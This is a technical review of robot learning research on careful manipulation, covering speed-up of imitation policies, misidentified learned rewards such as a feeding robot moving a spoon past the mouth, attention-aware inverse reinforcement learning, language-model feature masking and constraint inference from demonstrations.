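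ACT, a type of policy that predicts a short run of future actions at once, went from 77% success to 82% across 11 simulated tasks while working 2.1 times as fast. The largest speedup was about threefold. On a real robot, ACT put a pen in a cup in 24 of 30 trials, averaging 8.3 seconds, compared with 16 of 30 at 19.5 seconds before the speedup. Guo and colleagues suggest that success sometimes rose because a faster policy makes fewer decisions, so its errors have fewer chances to accumulate. However, another type of policy dropped from 28 successes to 25 in 30 trials at a conveyor belt.

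Most of the operators' slowness was unnecessary for these tasks, but some was needed. When Guo and colleagues played all parts of a simulated cube-transfer task at three times the original speed, ACT's success fell from 72% to 47%. DemoSpeedup finished slightly sooner and succeeded 81% of the time. Since the total times were nearly the same, the difference in success depended on where the robot went slowly.

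Entropy also detected some real precautions. One was the moment when the robot withdrew its gripper from beside a plate without knocking the plate over, although the gripper and plate were not in contact. An alternative rule that kept the robot slow around each change of contact had lower success in all four comparisons.

The method could easily fail for a full cup in open space. People can carry the cup equally gently along many routes, so the proposed actions would be scattered and the method would class the trip as casual. Guo and colleagues found that it classed most movements of objects through the air as casual. Playing a trip at four times the speed multiplies its accelerations by 16. If a smooth half-meter trip took three seconds in the demonstration, its peak acceleration would rise from 0.3 to about 5 meters per second squared, twice what our cup can take even without sloshing.

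### Slowing down at critical actions

*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the shape of the movement and the state of the gripper to choose the robot's speed. It approximates each demonstrated path with straight segments, placing more waypoints where the motion is complicated. It marks dense clusters of waypoints as critical, and the policy learns to predict these marks along with its actions. The system can also treat an action as critical whenever the policy predicts that the gripper will open or close. The robot uses a slow setting for critical actions and a fast one for the rest.

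In simulation, the researchers removed this slowing and kept the rest of the system. The table gives success rates and the average duration of successful runs.

| Task | With slowing | Without slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 100%, 0.6 s | 97%, 0.6 s |
| Moving a can | 92%, 1.8 s | 95%, 1.6 s |
| Stacking blocks | 98%, 1.6 s | 94%, 1.7 s |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 86%, 6.4 s | 64%, 2.5 s |
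| Putting away a mug | 72%, 8.1 s | 44%, 5.4 s |

Slowing down made a large difference for the nut and the mug and almost none for the other three. This is better evidence of its effect than the system's results on real robots. There, the system beat an ordinary policy running at five times normal speed in six of seven tasks, but it also had a more accurate controller and smoother predictions, so it is unclear how much the slowing contributed.

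Some failures came from speed itself. A simulated robot threw the can out of its workspace, and a real one dropped fruit when its motion became jerky. Still, SAIL's two signals, gripper changes and complicated paths, wouldn't necessarily make a robot slow down while carrying a full cup. The gripper stays closed for the whole trip, and a straight path needs few waypoints, so the robot would probably pick up the cup slowly, carry it at full speed and put it down slowly. Both signals, like low entropy, correlate with precision, but none of the three measures how full a cup is.

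### Failures caused by the controller

A robot that fails at high speed may also have received commands it cannot carry out. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the controller moves the gripper at most 5 centimeters along each axis per step. Speeding up a recording means merging steps, so two movements of 3 centimeters become one command for 6. The robot moves only 5, so it doesn't reach the position that came next in the policy's training data.

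In the can task, at 1.5 times the original speed, 30% of the merged commands exceeded the controller's limit and the success rate was 87%. At twice the speed, 60% exceeded it and the success rate was 60%. At three times, 72% exceeded it and the success rate was 1%. When Li and colleagues merged steps only if the total stayed within the limit, the success rate was 96% at an average of 1.37 times the original speed. Much of the drop in success therefore came from the controller rather than the can.

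Li and colleagues' results also count against using entropy to choose which parts to speed up here. Speeding up the high-entropy parts, as DemoSpeedup does, worked worse than speeding up the low-entropy ones, because the operators were already moving fast in the high-entropy parts and had left no room to speed up. However, Li and colleagues tested their own version of DemoSpeedup, and only in simulation. The limit doesn't explain everything, since versions with the same speed and share of excessive commands still differed by up to nine percentage points.

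### An expert and a learner at the same speeds

These studies mostly test how fast a learned policy can go. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) test whether a policy copes with speed as well as the expert it learned from. In their simulation, a humanoid robot picks up a small parcel, turns it by 90 degrees, carries it 33 centimeters and inserts it into an open-fronted box with 10 millimeters to spare on each side.

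The expert was a program that followed the same path at every speed. It supplied 297 successful demonstrations at speeds between half and twice normal, and the learner received the speed as an input. Only the steps after the grasp changed speed. The researchers tested the expert and the learner 100 times each at every test speed, from the same starting positions.

| Speed | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
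| 0.5× | 100% | 84% |
| 1× | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5× | 99% | 91% |
| 2× | 84% | 53% |
| 2.25× | 80% | 36% |
| 2.5× | 29% | 0% |
| 3× | 0% | 0% |

Changing the expert's speed was close to a clean intervention, because its path and grasp stayed the same, so going slowly did help it insert the parcel. The learner did not always benefit from slowing down, and did worse at half speed than at normal speed.

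Testing only at normal speed would have made the two look equally good. Distribution shift in speed cannot explain the gap at double speed, because the demonstrations included that speed. More demonstrations did not close the gap. Increasing them from 50 to 297 raised the learner's success from 27% to 100% at normal speed, but only from 46% to 53% at double speed.

This learner was the best of three that differed only in their random starting values. The other two succeeded 70% and 62% of the time at normal speed, and 36% and 14% at double speed.

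At double speed, the learner grasped and lifted the parcel every time. Of its 47 failures, 35 were misaligned insertions and 10 were jams, while all 16 of the expert's failures were jams. To test the grasps, Enwerem and colleagues let the learner pick up the parcel and then moved its hand the way the expert would have. It never lost the parcel on the way to the box, but it completed only 64 of 100 attempts, compared with 95 when the expert grasped the parcel. Some failures may have started with how the parcel sat in the hand, but the experiment cannot separate this from what happened at the box.

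These results don't show causal confusion, since the experiment had no misleading cue. They also provide little evidence about carrying, because a solid parcel is safe in the hand during the part of the trip when coffee might spill.

### Pouring almonds

None of these speed-up studies measured spilled liquid or broken objects. Guo and colleagues' robots handled bowls, plates and cups, and SAIL's handled fruit, cups and a rubber chicken, but the researchers counted completed tasks instead. The parcel was rigid. Hynninen and Kyrki used real water, but their robot did not learn its motion from people.

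SpeedTuning comes closest, with a task where a robot opens a container and pours almonds into it from a can. An ordinary imitation policy sets the robot's movements, and a second policy, trained by trial and error, sets their speed. The second policy's reward is a bonus for completing the task plus αv², where v is the speed multiplier and α is the weight on speed.

The robot learned to open the lid and pick up the can quickly, slow down while carrying and pouring, and speed up again to put the can back. It took 200 time steps instead of 500. Yuan and colleagues say that it slowed down to prevent spilling. The robot slowed down even though it received more reward for going fast, so its slowness is better evidence that these steps need to be slow than an operator's slowness would be.

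However, almonds don't slosh like coffee, and the reward counted completed tasks, not almonds on the table. The robot may instead have learned to slow down whenever its arm was in the pouring position. Repeating the task with an empty can would help distinguish these explanations, since a robot that slowed down because of the almonds would not slow down without them. Yuan and colleagues report no such trial.

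## Experiments on learning the reward behind careful motion

The robot that slowed down to pour almonds was maximizing a reward that engineers had written. A robot can also learn its reward from people. If it learns that spills are bad, it doesn't need a bare table as a cue, so it could avoid the trouble with copying people's movements. But several rewards can fit the same recordings, so the robot may learn the wrong one.

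*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains how this happens. If every action scores the same, any behavior is optimal, including whatever the person did. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the best actions unchanged. Two rewards that differ in substance can also make the same behavior best. In the imaginary set of 100 cup recordings, a small penalty for time explains the speeds when combined with either a penalty for spills or a penalty for hurrying across bare tables.

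A wrong reward can also lead a robot further astray than a wrong cloned policy, because the robot searches for the behavior that scores highest, which may be one nobody demonstrated.

### A spoon that moves past the mouth

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with simulated robots, one of which fed a person with a spoon. Their robots learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of motions. The standard model of such comparisons is

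P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two motions. If B scores 2 points more than A, people should choose B about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward until it predicts the recorded choices well.

The researchers took a robot that was already good at feeding and had it act at random on anywhere from none to all of its steps, which produced 324 motions of varying quality. They picked the better motion in each of the 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward, which they knew, rather than human judgment. They learned a reward from these comparisons and trained a new robot to maximize it, then did the same for two other tasks.

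| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |

The feeding robot often moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Let d be the spoon's distance past the mouth in centimeters, negative when the spoon is in front of it. A sensible reward would be −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. But a reward of d ranks the positions −10, −5 and 0 in the same order. The rankings differ only once the spoon passes the mouth. At 10 centimeters past it, −|d| is −10 and d is 10. Few if any of the 324 motions went past the mouth, and the test comparisons used motions of the same kind, so the high accuracy could not reveal the error.

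The new robot failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because the robot was poorly trained. Under the learned reward, it scored 277 on average, compared with 124 for a robot trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, the new robot averaged −27 and the other robot 129.

Success at feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140, but more comparisons hardly helped with scratching. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the robot for leaving the range of situations in the comparisons, but this made performance even worse.

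### Inputs that mislead and inputs that are missing

In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The learned reward also received the arm's joint angles and speeds as inputs. In the training data, fast rotation coincided with slightly higher reward, and the new robot folded its arm and spun. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, the robot's performance improved drastically.

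Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses. A developer who hides the state of the table from a cup-carrying robot could have the same problem with speed. If slower was always better among the recorded trips with full cups, the robot could learn to maximize slowness and never deliver the coffee.

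Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested a similar problem in simulation. An agent crosses a grid to a goal, carrying a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a sign of success. A reward learned from these recordings can favor still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

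Chen and colleagues' remedy selects the comparisons that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. On the simplest task, it raised the average score over five runs from 12.9 to 18.1, though they acknowledge that the statistical evidence for the improvement is not particularly strong.

Scratching failed for a different reason. A successful scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, move a minimum distance from its last point of contact, and press no harder than a set limit. The reward network's inputs contained enough information to determine this, but the network never learned to combine the conditions, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added one input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. An equivalent input for a robot that carries cups would indicate whether anything has spilled.

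In another feeding experiment, when the learned reward had no information about where the food was, the new robot brought the spoon to the mouth but dropped the food on the way, and succeeded only 4.0% of the time. With that information, it succeeded 97.3% of the time, well above the 60.3% in the table, perhaps because this comparison used a larger reward network, which also helped with feeding.

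A robot trained on the true reward, which registered when food fell off the spoon, succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food. Similarly, a robot might learn to carry an opaque cup well if something measured spills during training.

### Comparisons with a stated reason

A person who compares two motions can also say why one is better. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested whether giving these reasons prevents confusion between size and color. In their simulated tasks, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always the same color within a task, such as red in the picking-up task. They swapped the colors for the test.

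Their method represents each motion as a list of numbers φ and the stated reason as another list ψ of the same length. It splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward is trained to predict each choice from φ∥ alone. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes φ⊥ to add the same amount to both motions' scores. If the reason for a choice is "the cube is larger", color should end up in φ⊥, where it cannot affect the choice.

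With camera images and two training tasks, a reward learned without reasons picked the right motion in only 16.7% of the color-swapped comparisons for picking up a cube, much worse than guessing, because it had learned to rely so heavily on color. With reasons, accuracy was 70.7%. With four training tasks, accuracy rose to 53.3% without reasons and 96.0% with them, so more varied tasks helped but did not replace the reasons. In a version without images, accuracy was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

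A program supplied these reasons, and they were always correct. People may give an incomplete reason, or one that occurs to them only after they have chosen. For example, someone who prefers the slower of two trips with a cup of coffee might say "because it's smoother" without mentioning the coffee.

### Indifference and inattention

Demonstrations can also be ambiguous. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and her route passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't mind coffee near the laptop or was too busy to think about the laptop.

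In their model, each feature of a motion, such as its distance from the laptop, has a weight θ for how much the person cares about it. It also has an attention level β for how reliably her demonstrations reflect that concern. The probability that she demonstrates a motion τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i for that motion.

Suppose she can choose between two otherwise equally good routes, one 10 centimeters from the laptop and the other 40 centimeters from it. If we measure distance in tens of centimeters, φ is 1 for the near route and 4 for the far one.

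| Person | θ | β | Chance of the far route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and pays attention | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Cares but pays no attention | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Cares a great deal but pays no attention | 5 | 0 | 50% |

If she takes each route five times, the last three rows fit the recordings equally well. When β is zero, any θ predicts the same behavior. A milder form of the problem remains when she is somewhat attentive, because the formula contains only the product of β and θ. She takes the far route 57% of the time with θ = 1 and β = 0.1, and also with θ = 0.1 and β = 1.

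Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes one attention level for all features. If we set β to 1, her ten trips are about 5,200 times more probable with θ = 0 than with θ = 1. The robot would be very confident that she doesn't care about the laptop, but mostly because of the assumption.

Checking how well the learned reward fits the data would not reveal the mistake either. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that some sensible reward may always fit human behavior well enough, even if limited attention caused the behavior. To compare the two explanations in a driving task, the paper lets ordinary inverse reinforcement learning add a bonus for driving over patches of ice, so the method could mistake a driver who overlooks the ice for one who likes driving over it.

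### Asking about what varied

Merker and colleagues use the variance of each feature across demonstrations to decide what to ask. If a person watches the cup's angle closely, the angle will be similar in all her demonstrations, while a feature she ignores will vary. A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork. The computer then simulates demonstrators who do or don't attend to each feature, to estimate how much variance to expect in either case. Finally, it finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variances in the real demonstrations.

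The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. When it learns the reward, it assumes the person paid close attention to this feature in the new demonstrations and little attention to it in the old ones. It assumes the reverse for the other features.

In our example, if the person cares about the laptop and now attends to it, the probability that she takes the far route three times in a row is 86%. If she is indifferent, it is 12.5%. Three far-route answers would therefore favor caring over indifference by about seven to one.

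In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, these questions generally improved the reward faster than questions about randomly chosen features. The main exception was the cup's height above the table. Motions that were good in other respects tended to keep the cup low anyway, so little was left to correct.

However, a feature can also have low variance because the scene never changed. If the table was bare in every demonstration, the amount of clutter has zero variance. The method would treat this as a sign of close attention and produce no question about clutter, although the demonstrations contain no information about it. Merker and colleagues list constant features among the causes of ambiguous demonstrations, but their test is for features that vary too much.

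A developer could check for this by calculating how much each feature could have varied in the recorded scenes. The cup could have tilted, so a steady angle is evidence of care. No route across a bare table could have changed the amount of clutter on it, so the lack of variation is not evidence of whether the person cares about clutter. The check would still miss that a person cares about clutter if she cleared the table before the recording started. To catch such cases, the robot would have to ask about every feature that could not have varied, and a kitchen has many of them.

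### Twelve people and a mug

Merker and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. In one condition, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. In another, it first showed how it would move, and in the third, it only asked for a demonstration. Each person tried all three conditions, giving three demonstrations for a reward that did not account for distance from people and three for one that did not account for distance from the laptop.

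The researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed initial set, learned a reward from both, and scored the resulting motions on a scale where the worst and best differ by 1. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they saw the robot's motion. The differences were statistically significant, but the improvement was only about 2% of the scale.

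The improvement also depended on how the computer used the demonstrations. Only the condition with the named feature used the special attention levels, because it was the only one where the researchers knew what people had been asked to focus on. Without those levels, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When all three conditions used the levels, they no longer differed significantly. The study therefore supports combining a question with a matching assumption about attention, but provides little evidence that the question alone led to more useful demonstrations.

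The question changed what people did. They reported focusing on the named feature, and their handling of the other features became less consistent. But some understood "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others went as far away as they could, so the average distance hardly changed. A question such as "How close to the laptop may I carry a full mug?" might have prevented this.

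The study did not test whether the method can tell indifference from inattention. The researchers told all participants in advance that the mug should stay upright, low, and away from electronics and people, so nobody had reason to be indifferent. The robot's question also named the right feature every time. A stronger test would include people who don't mind a mug near the laptop and measure whether the robot learns a weight near zero for them.

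### Full mugs and empty mugs

A robot that gave distance from the laptop exactly the right weight would still miss the reason for care, and would take the same detour with an empty mug. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) address this by learning how the situation changes the importance of each feature. For instance, a cup's tilt matters more when the cup is fuller.

People compare two scenes with respect to a single feature. One scene might have an empty mug close to the laptop and the other a full mug close to it, and the person says in which one the robot keeps a more appropriate distance from the laptop. People can also answer that the scenes are equal. If they say this about an empty mug at 5 centimeters and at 50, the robot learns that distance doesn't matter when the mug is empty. Separate questions establish how much the person cares about the laptop compared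 with other things.

With simulated people, building rewards this way took a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. In a study with 12 real people, participants were able to teach the robot their own preferences about such situations.

These answers link the detour to the fullness of the mug, which is part of the reason for care. Because someone constructed the scenes, the answers can separate fullness from other cues even if no demonstration does. But the simulated robot received fullness as a number, which a robot with a camera would have to estimate. The answers also don't show which harm the person is trying to prevent. A person might keep full mugs away from the laptop to protect the keyboard or to avoid refilling the mug.

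### A language model that marks what matters

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to narrow down the possible rewards. A robot carries a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the positions of all of these and the gripper's orientation. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0) to the instruction.

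Training then slightly changes one number at a time and penalizes the reward r if it responds to an irrelevant one:

L_mask = average of Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here s is the original state and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with number j changed. If the person's position is irrelevant and moving it changes the reward from 0.8 to 0.5, the penalty increases by 0.3. A reward that ignores the person's position adds no penalty for this move. Training minimizes this penalty together with the usual error in explaining the demonstrations.

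The penalty can decide between rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. In the cup recordings, for example, one reward might depend on how full the cup is and another on whether the table is bare. If the language model marks the table's contents as irrelevant, the penalty rules out the second reward without new recordings. But if the model wrongly marks fullness as irrelevant, the penalty will favor the wrong reward.

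When an instruction is too vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the person's demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person made a detour around a laptop, the model completes the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop".

The learned rewards correctly ranked two motions up to 15% more often than rewards from an earlier method that used the instruction only as an extra input. That method needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. With 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot, the gap in quality between the selected motions and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller with the new rewards than with the earlier method's. When the researchers supplied the correct marks themselves, the gap was 59.4% smaller, so errors in marking made the selected motions noticeably worse.

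The next table shows how accurate the model's marks were. Precision is the share of the numbers it marked relevant that were actually relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that it marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then completed from the demonstration | 0.71 | 0.88 |

When precision is low, some irrelevant numbers are not penalized, and the robot does about as well as it would have without the marks. Low recall seems more dangerous for careful handling, because the robot then learns to ignore something that matters. Completing the instructions improved precision but slightly lowered recall. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues reduce the harm from wrong marks by penalizing unmarked numbers instead of deleting them, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark.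 Rewards trained with the unmarked numbers deleted did much worse when the marks came from the language model.

The robot can learn to keep a mug away from a laptop, but it has to treat full and empty mugs alike because none of the 19 numbers describes the mug's contents.

### Where the reason comes from

In these methods, the language model's common sense arguably supplies the reason for the careful motion, and the demonstration contributes very little. In an example from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, and a robot could wrongly conclude that it should always avoid laptops. The language model compares the demonstrations with shortest paths and describes the person's intent as keeping liquids away from electronics that water can damage. The robot can then treat a new object, such as a phone, as it would treat the laptop. The demonstrations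 show only movements around a laptop, so the model must have learned from text that water damages electronics.

Merker and colleagues' filter relies even more explicitly on common sense. In the prompt, they describe a fragile ceramic cup that might slip and ask which features a typical human would consider necessary, so the answer would be the same whoever gave the demonstrations.

The results of *Masked IRL* count against the stronger version of the objection, that the demonstration does nothing. The researchers used 242 preferences, including both keeping the mug close to the laptop and keeping it away, so the common-sense assumption that coffee should stay away from laptops would often be wrong. In the test with vague instructions, the person either left out which of three objects she meant or named an object without saying whether to stay close to it or away from it. If both kinds of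 instruction were equally common, guessing would be right about 42% of the time. The language model was right 76.4% of the time, although it could occasionally give more than one answer. It must have used the demonstrations to find out what the person wanted.

The robot can know that she wants the mug away from the laptop without knowing why. The language model can suggest plausible reasons, and the demonstrations can rule some of them out. This is a legitimate use of outside knowledge, like using physics to calculate when coffee spills. This approach fails when the person's actual reason is unusual. Suppose she steers every mug around an old chessboard because her grandfather made it and she doesn't want it scratched. A language model might well conclude that she is protecting the wood from liquid, and the robot would then drag an empty steel mug across the board.

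To test whether the model's description of a person's goal comes from her behavior or from common sense, an experimenter could give it demonstrations in which she takes the same detour with empty mugs. If the model still describes her goal as protecting the board from liquid, the description comes from common sense.

People can also state the reason themselves. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that revises a robot's list of relevant features when someone corrects it. The correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" includes both the object and the harm. A language model adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to distance from electronics, and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl. The system then uses demonstrations to set each feature's weight.

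In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behavior. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people who typed corrections for a simulated arm rated FLEX better than two alternatives at understanding their intent, but the researchers had told them which preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which this study did not cover.

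Generalizing the correction also requires a guess, even when the person has given the reason. The category "electronics" includes a phone but not a passport, which coffee would also ruin. "Things that liquid would damage" includes both and would be closer to what she said.

FLEX also does not use what a correction such as "Stay even further away from the laptop" reveals about how strong the person's preference is. The robot has to learn this from demonstrations, as a weight that it trades off against other goals. If the weight is low enough, the robot will carry coffee over the laptop whenever the detour is long. The person may have meant that it should never do so, and learning such a hard prohibition calls for methods that infer constraints from the detours people take.

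## Inferring constraints from what a person did not do

A person who carries coffee around a laptop has passed up a shorter route over it. If she wanted to arrive soon and could have taken the shorter route, something probably ruled it out. *Masked IRL* compares a detour with the shortest path to fill in what a vague instruction leaves out, but the same comparison can also be used to infer a hard prohibition. Constraint inference methods use it to try to infer what a person had to avoid from recordings in which she always avoided it.

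Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, formalize this argument. They assume that the person obeyed every constraint and moved almost as efficiently as the constraints allowed. Any much more efficient motion must therefore break a constraint. Their method generates many such motions, then looks for a set of forbidden places that every one of them enters and none of the person's recorded motions do.

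If the short route passes over a laptop and then a tablecloth, her detour shows only that at least one of them was off limits. To find out which, the developer needs trips where the short route crosses only one of them.

### Three routes past a laptop

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the strict argument with probabilities, so that a computer can rank constraints by how well they explain the recordings. They start from a model of the task without the unknown constraint. In this model, a motion ξ is more probable the higher its reward R(ξ):

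P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible motions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding something removes motions from this sum, so Z shrinks and every remaining motion becomes more probable. Since the rewards of the recorded motions are fixed, the best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without removing any recorded motion.

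A three-by-three grid is enough to show how this works. A person carries a full cup from the middle square on the left to the middle square on the right. Each step takes her one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. A laptop lies in the center square, so she can go over it, pass it on the window side or pass it on the sink side. She loses one point for each square-width she travels.

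| Route | Length | No constraint | Center forbidden | Center and sink side forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 2.00 | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Window side | 2.83 | 23.3% | 50% | 100% |
| Sink side | 2.83 | 23.3% | 50% | 0% |

If the recordings show ten detours, five on each side, forbidding the center makes the set about 2,100 times more probable. The method cannot also forbid the sink side, because five of the detours went that way.

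If all ten detours went past the window, however, forbidding the sink side too would make them another 1,024 times more probable, even though she may have chosen the window side only because she likes the view. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the method can choose any constraint, the best explanation is always to forbid everything that nobody did. They therefore add simple constraints one at a time, beginning with the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the next one hardly improves the match between predicted and recorded motions. Their method would still forbid the sink side here, because doing so improves the match by about 0.7 on their scale, and they stopped only when the improvement fell to 0.1.

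They tested the method on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. It correctly identified a forbidden square, a forbidden move and a forbidden type of square. It did not find a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the bottom right corner would make that move. For the same reason, recordings of people carrying coffee contain no evidence of a rule against emptying the cup onto a keyboard. This gap is usually harmless, since a robot with the same goal also gains nothing from the forbidden action.

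In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method found the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it as forbidden. Scobee and Sastry had first learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. A developer could do the same with cups by learning a person's preferred routes from trips with an empty cup and then looking for what changes when the cup is full. If the person always walks on the window side, the empty-cup baseline would include that preference, and the method would not need to forbid the sink side.

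### Detours with other causes

The method must be given the person's goal. Suppose dropping a spoon in the sink on her way is worth three points to her. She would then take the sink side 86% of the time even with no constraint. If the model of her goal counts only distance, the method will infer from ten such trips that the laptop and the window side are forbidden. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function for a related reason. If a constraint appears in the reward as a penalty, it is unclear whether the person moved to avoid the penalty or to get something else she wanted.

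The inference also requires the person to act close to optimally, and the conclusion can depend on how close. The detour in the grid is 2.83 squares long. If we assume her route is at most 20% longer than the shortest permitted route, that route must be at least 2.36 squares long, so the direct route of 2 squares was forbidden. If hers could be up to 50% longer, the shortest permitted route could be as short as 1.89 squares, so the detour doesn't show that the direct route was forbidden.

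Out of habit, people can keep taking a detour after they no longer need to. In a reaching experiment reported in *Impaired Motor Recycling during Action Selection in Parkinson's Disease*, an obstacle kept affecting the path of people's hands after they had cleared it, and the effect faded over the following movements. *Neural correlates of learning and trajectory planning in the posterior parietal cortex* describes similar after-effects in monkeys once the experimenters had removed an obstacle, although these disappeared after months of training. If a person keeps swinging a cup around the spot where a laptop used to be, a robot inferring constraints from the person's movements could wrongly treat the empty spot as off limits.

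People also pick up detours from each other. In *Moving higher and higher*, participants watched an actor point to a series of targets with a low, high or exaggeratedly high movement, with or without obstacles between the targets. They then pointed to the same targets in their own way, with no obstacles. The height of the actor's movement influenced theirs whether or not an obstacle explained it. If a developer shows new demonstrators a sample video, several of them may therefore reproduce the detour in it, and the method would count their recordings as independent evidence.

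The third assumption is that the developer knows what else the person could have done. If a chair outside the picture blocked the direct route, she could not have taken it. Scobee and Sastry count both rules and physical limits as constraints. In their example, a car is constrained by a speed limit and by the acceleration its engine can produce. This is reasonable for predicting what the car will do, but a robot needs to know whether the person chose not to carry coffee over the laptop or was unable to.

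The constraints that the method can choose from must also be able to depend on whatever made the person careful. Suppose she carries full cups around the laptop but empty cups straight over it. The recordings with empty cups show that the space above the laptop is not off limits in itself. If the model has a feature for fullness, the method can still forbid full cups there, which would be close to her actual reason. Without that feature, it has to permit every cup.

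Even with a feature for fullness, constraint inference, like behavioral cloning, cannot determine from the imaginary set of 100 cup recordings whether the person moved slowly because the cup was full or because the table was bare. The two always occurred together. Forbidding fast movement with a full cup therefore removes exactly the same unrecorded trips as forbidding fast movement over a bare table, so both constraints make the recordings equally probable. Once the method has chosen one, adding the other removes nothing more.

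Finally, a single lapse can keep the method from learning a constraint. If she goes around the laptop with a full cup 199 times but over it once, when the phone is ringing, the method can no longer infer that the route over the laptop is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they hope to relax this requirement.

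### From slow movement to a speed limit

Constraints can apply to speed as well as place. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) simulated a robot arm that could move at up to 0.58 meters per second in each direction. The demonstrations kept to lower limits of 0.48 in one direction and 0.19 in another, as if a user preferred slower motion. A computer program supplied 30 of the demonstrations.

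The method trains a policy to maximize reward and treats the policy's motions as suspect when they score better than the demonstrations. It then marks as forbidden only the parts of those motions that differ enough from anything demonstrated. The resulting robot broke the hidden speed limits in 3.5% of its steps, compared with 28.1% for an earlier method.

With teleoperated data, the same procedure would probably infer a speed limit from the slowness of the equipment, and the robot would carry sponges as slowly as it carries soup.

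Peng and Billard also taught a robot arm to reach a target without going close to or over a group of cups. The robot still avoided the cups after the researchers moved the target and the starting point. But how far it stays away depends on a threshold that the developer sets by hand. The threshold determines how different from the demonstrations a motion must be before the method forbids it. At zero, the method forbids nearly everything that nobody demonstrated. Peng and Billard admit that choosing the threshold can be tricky, and note that infinitely many constraints can fit the same data.

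In a simulated test with tall cylinders, their method found about 94% of the forbidden space, but only about 48% of the space it marked was really forbidden. For a robot near cups, marking too much space as forbidden is better than marking too little, as long as some route to the target remains.

### A path cleared in advance

A person who moves the laptop before she carries the coffee has no reason to make a detour, so the recording shows a full cup passing through the center of the grid, where the laptop had been. If the model identifies squares by their position, it will treat the center as permitted after this one trip. The robot could then carry coffee over the laptop the next time someone leaves it there.

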